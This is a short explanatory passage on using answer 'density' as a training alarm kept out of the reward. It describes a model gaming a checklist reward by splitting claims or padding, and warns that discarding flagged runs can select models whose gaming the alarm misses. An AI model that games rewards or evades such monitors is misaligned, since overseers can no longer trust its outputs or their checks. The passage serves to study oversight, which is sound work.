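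When density is used as an alarm, it isn't part of the reward. Developers measure it on the same questions throughout training and read a sample of answers when it changes sharply. If density rises from 4.0 to 5.7 while the answers still cover six of ten checklist items, the model may be splitting claims or adding facts from outside the checklist. If density falls while coverage stays the same, the model may be padding.

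The model gets no direct reward for avoiding the alarm, but developers can still create some pressure to avoid it when they choose which training runs to keep. If they discard every run that sets off the alarm, they may select models whose fragmentation it doesn't detect.
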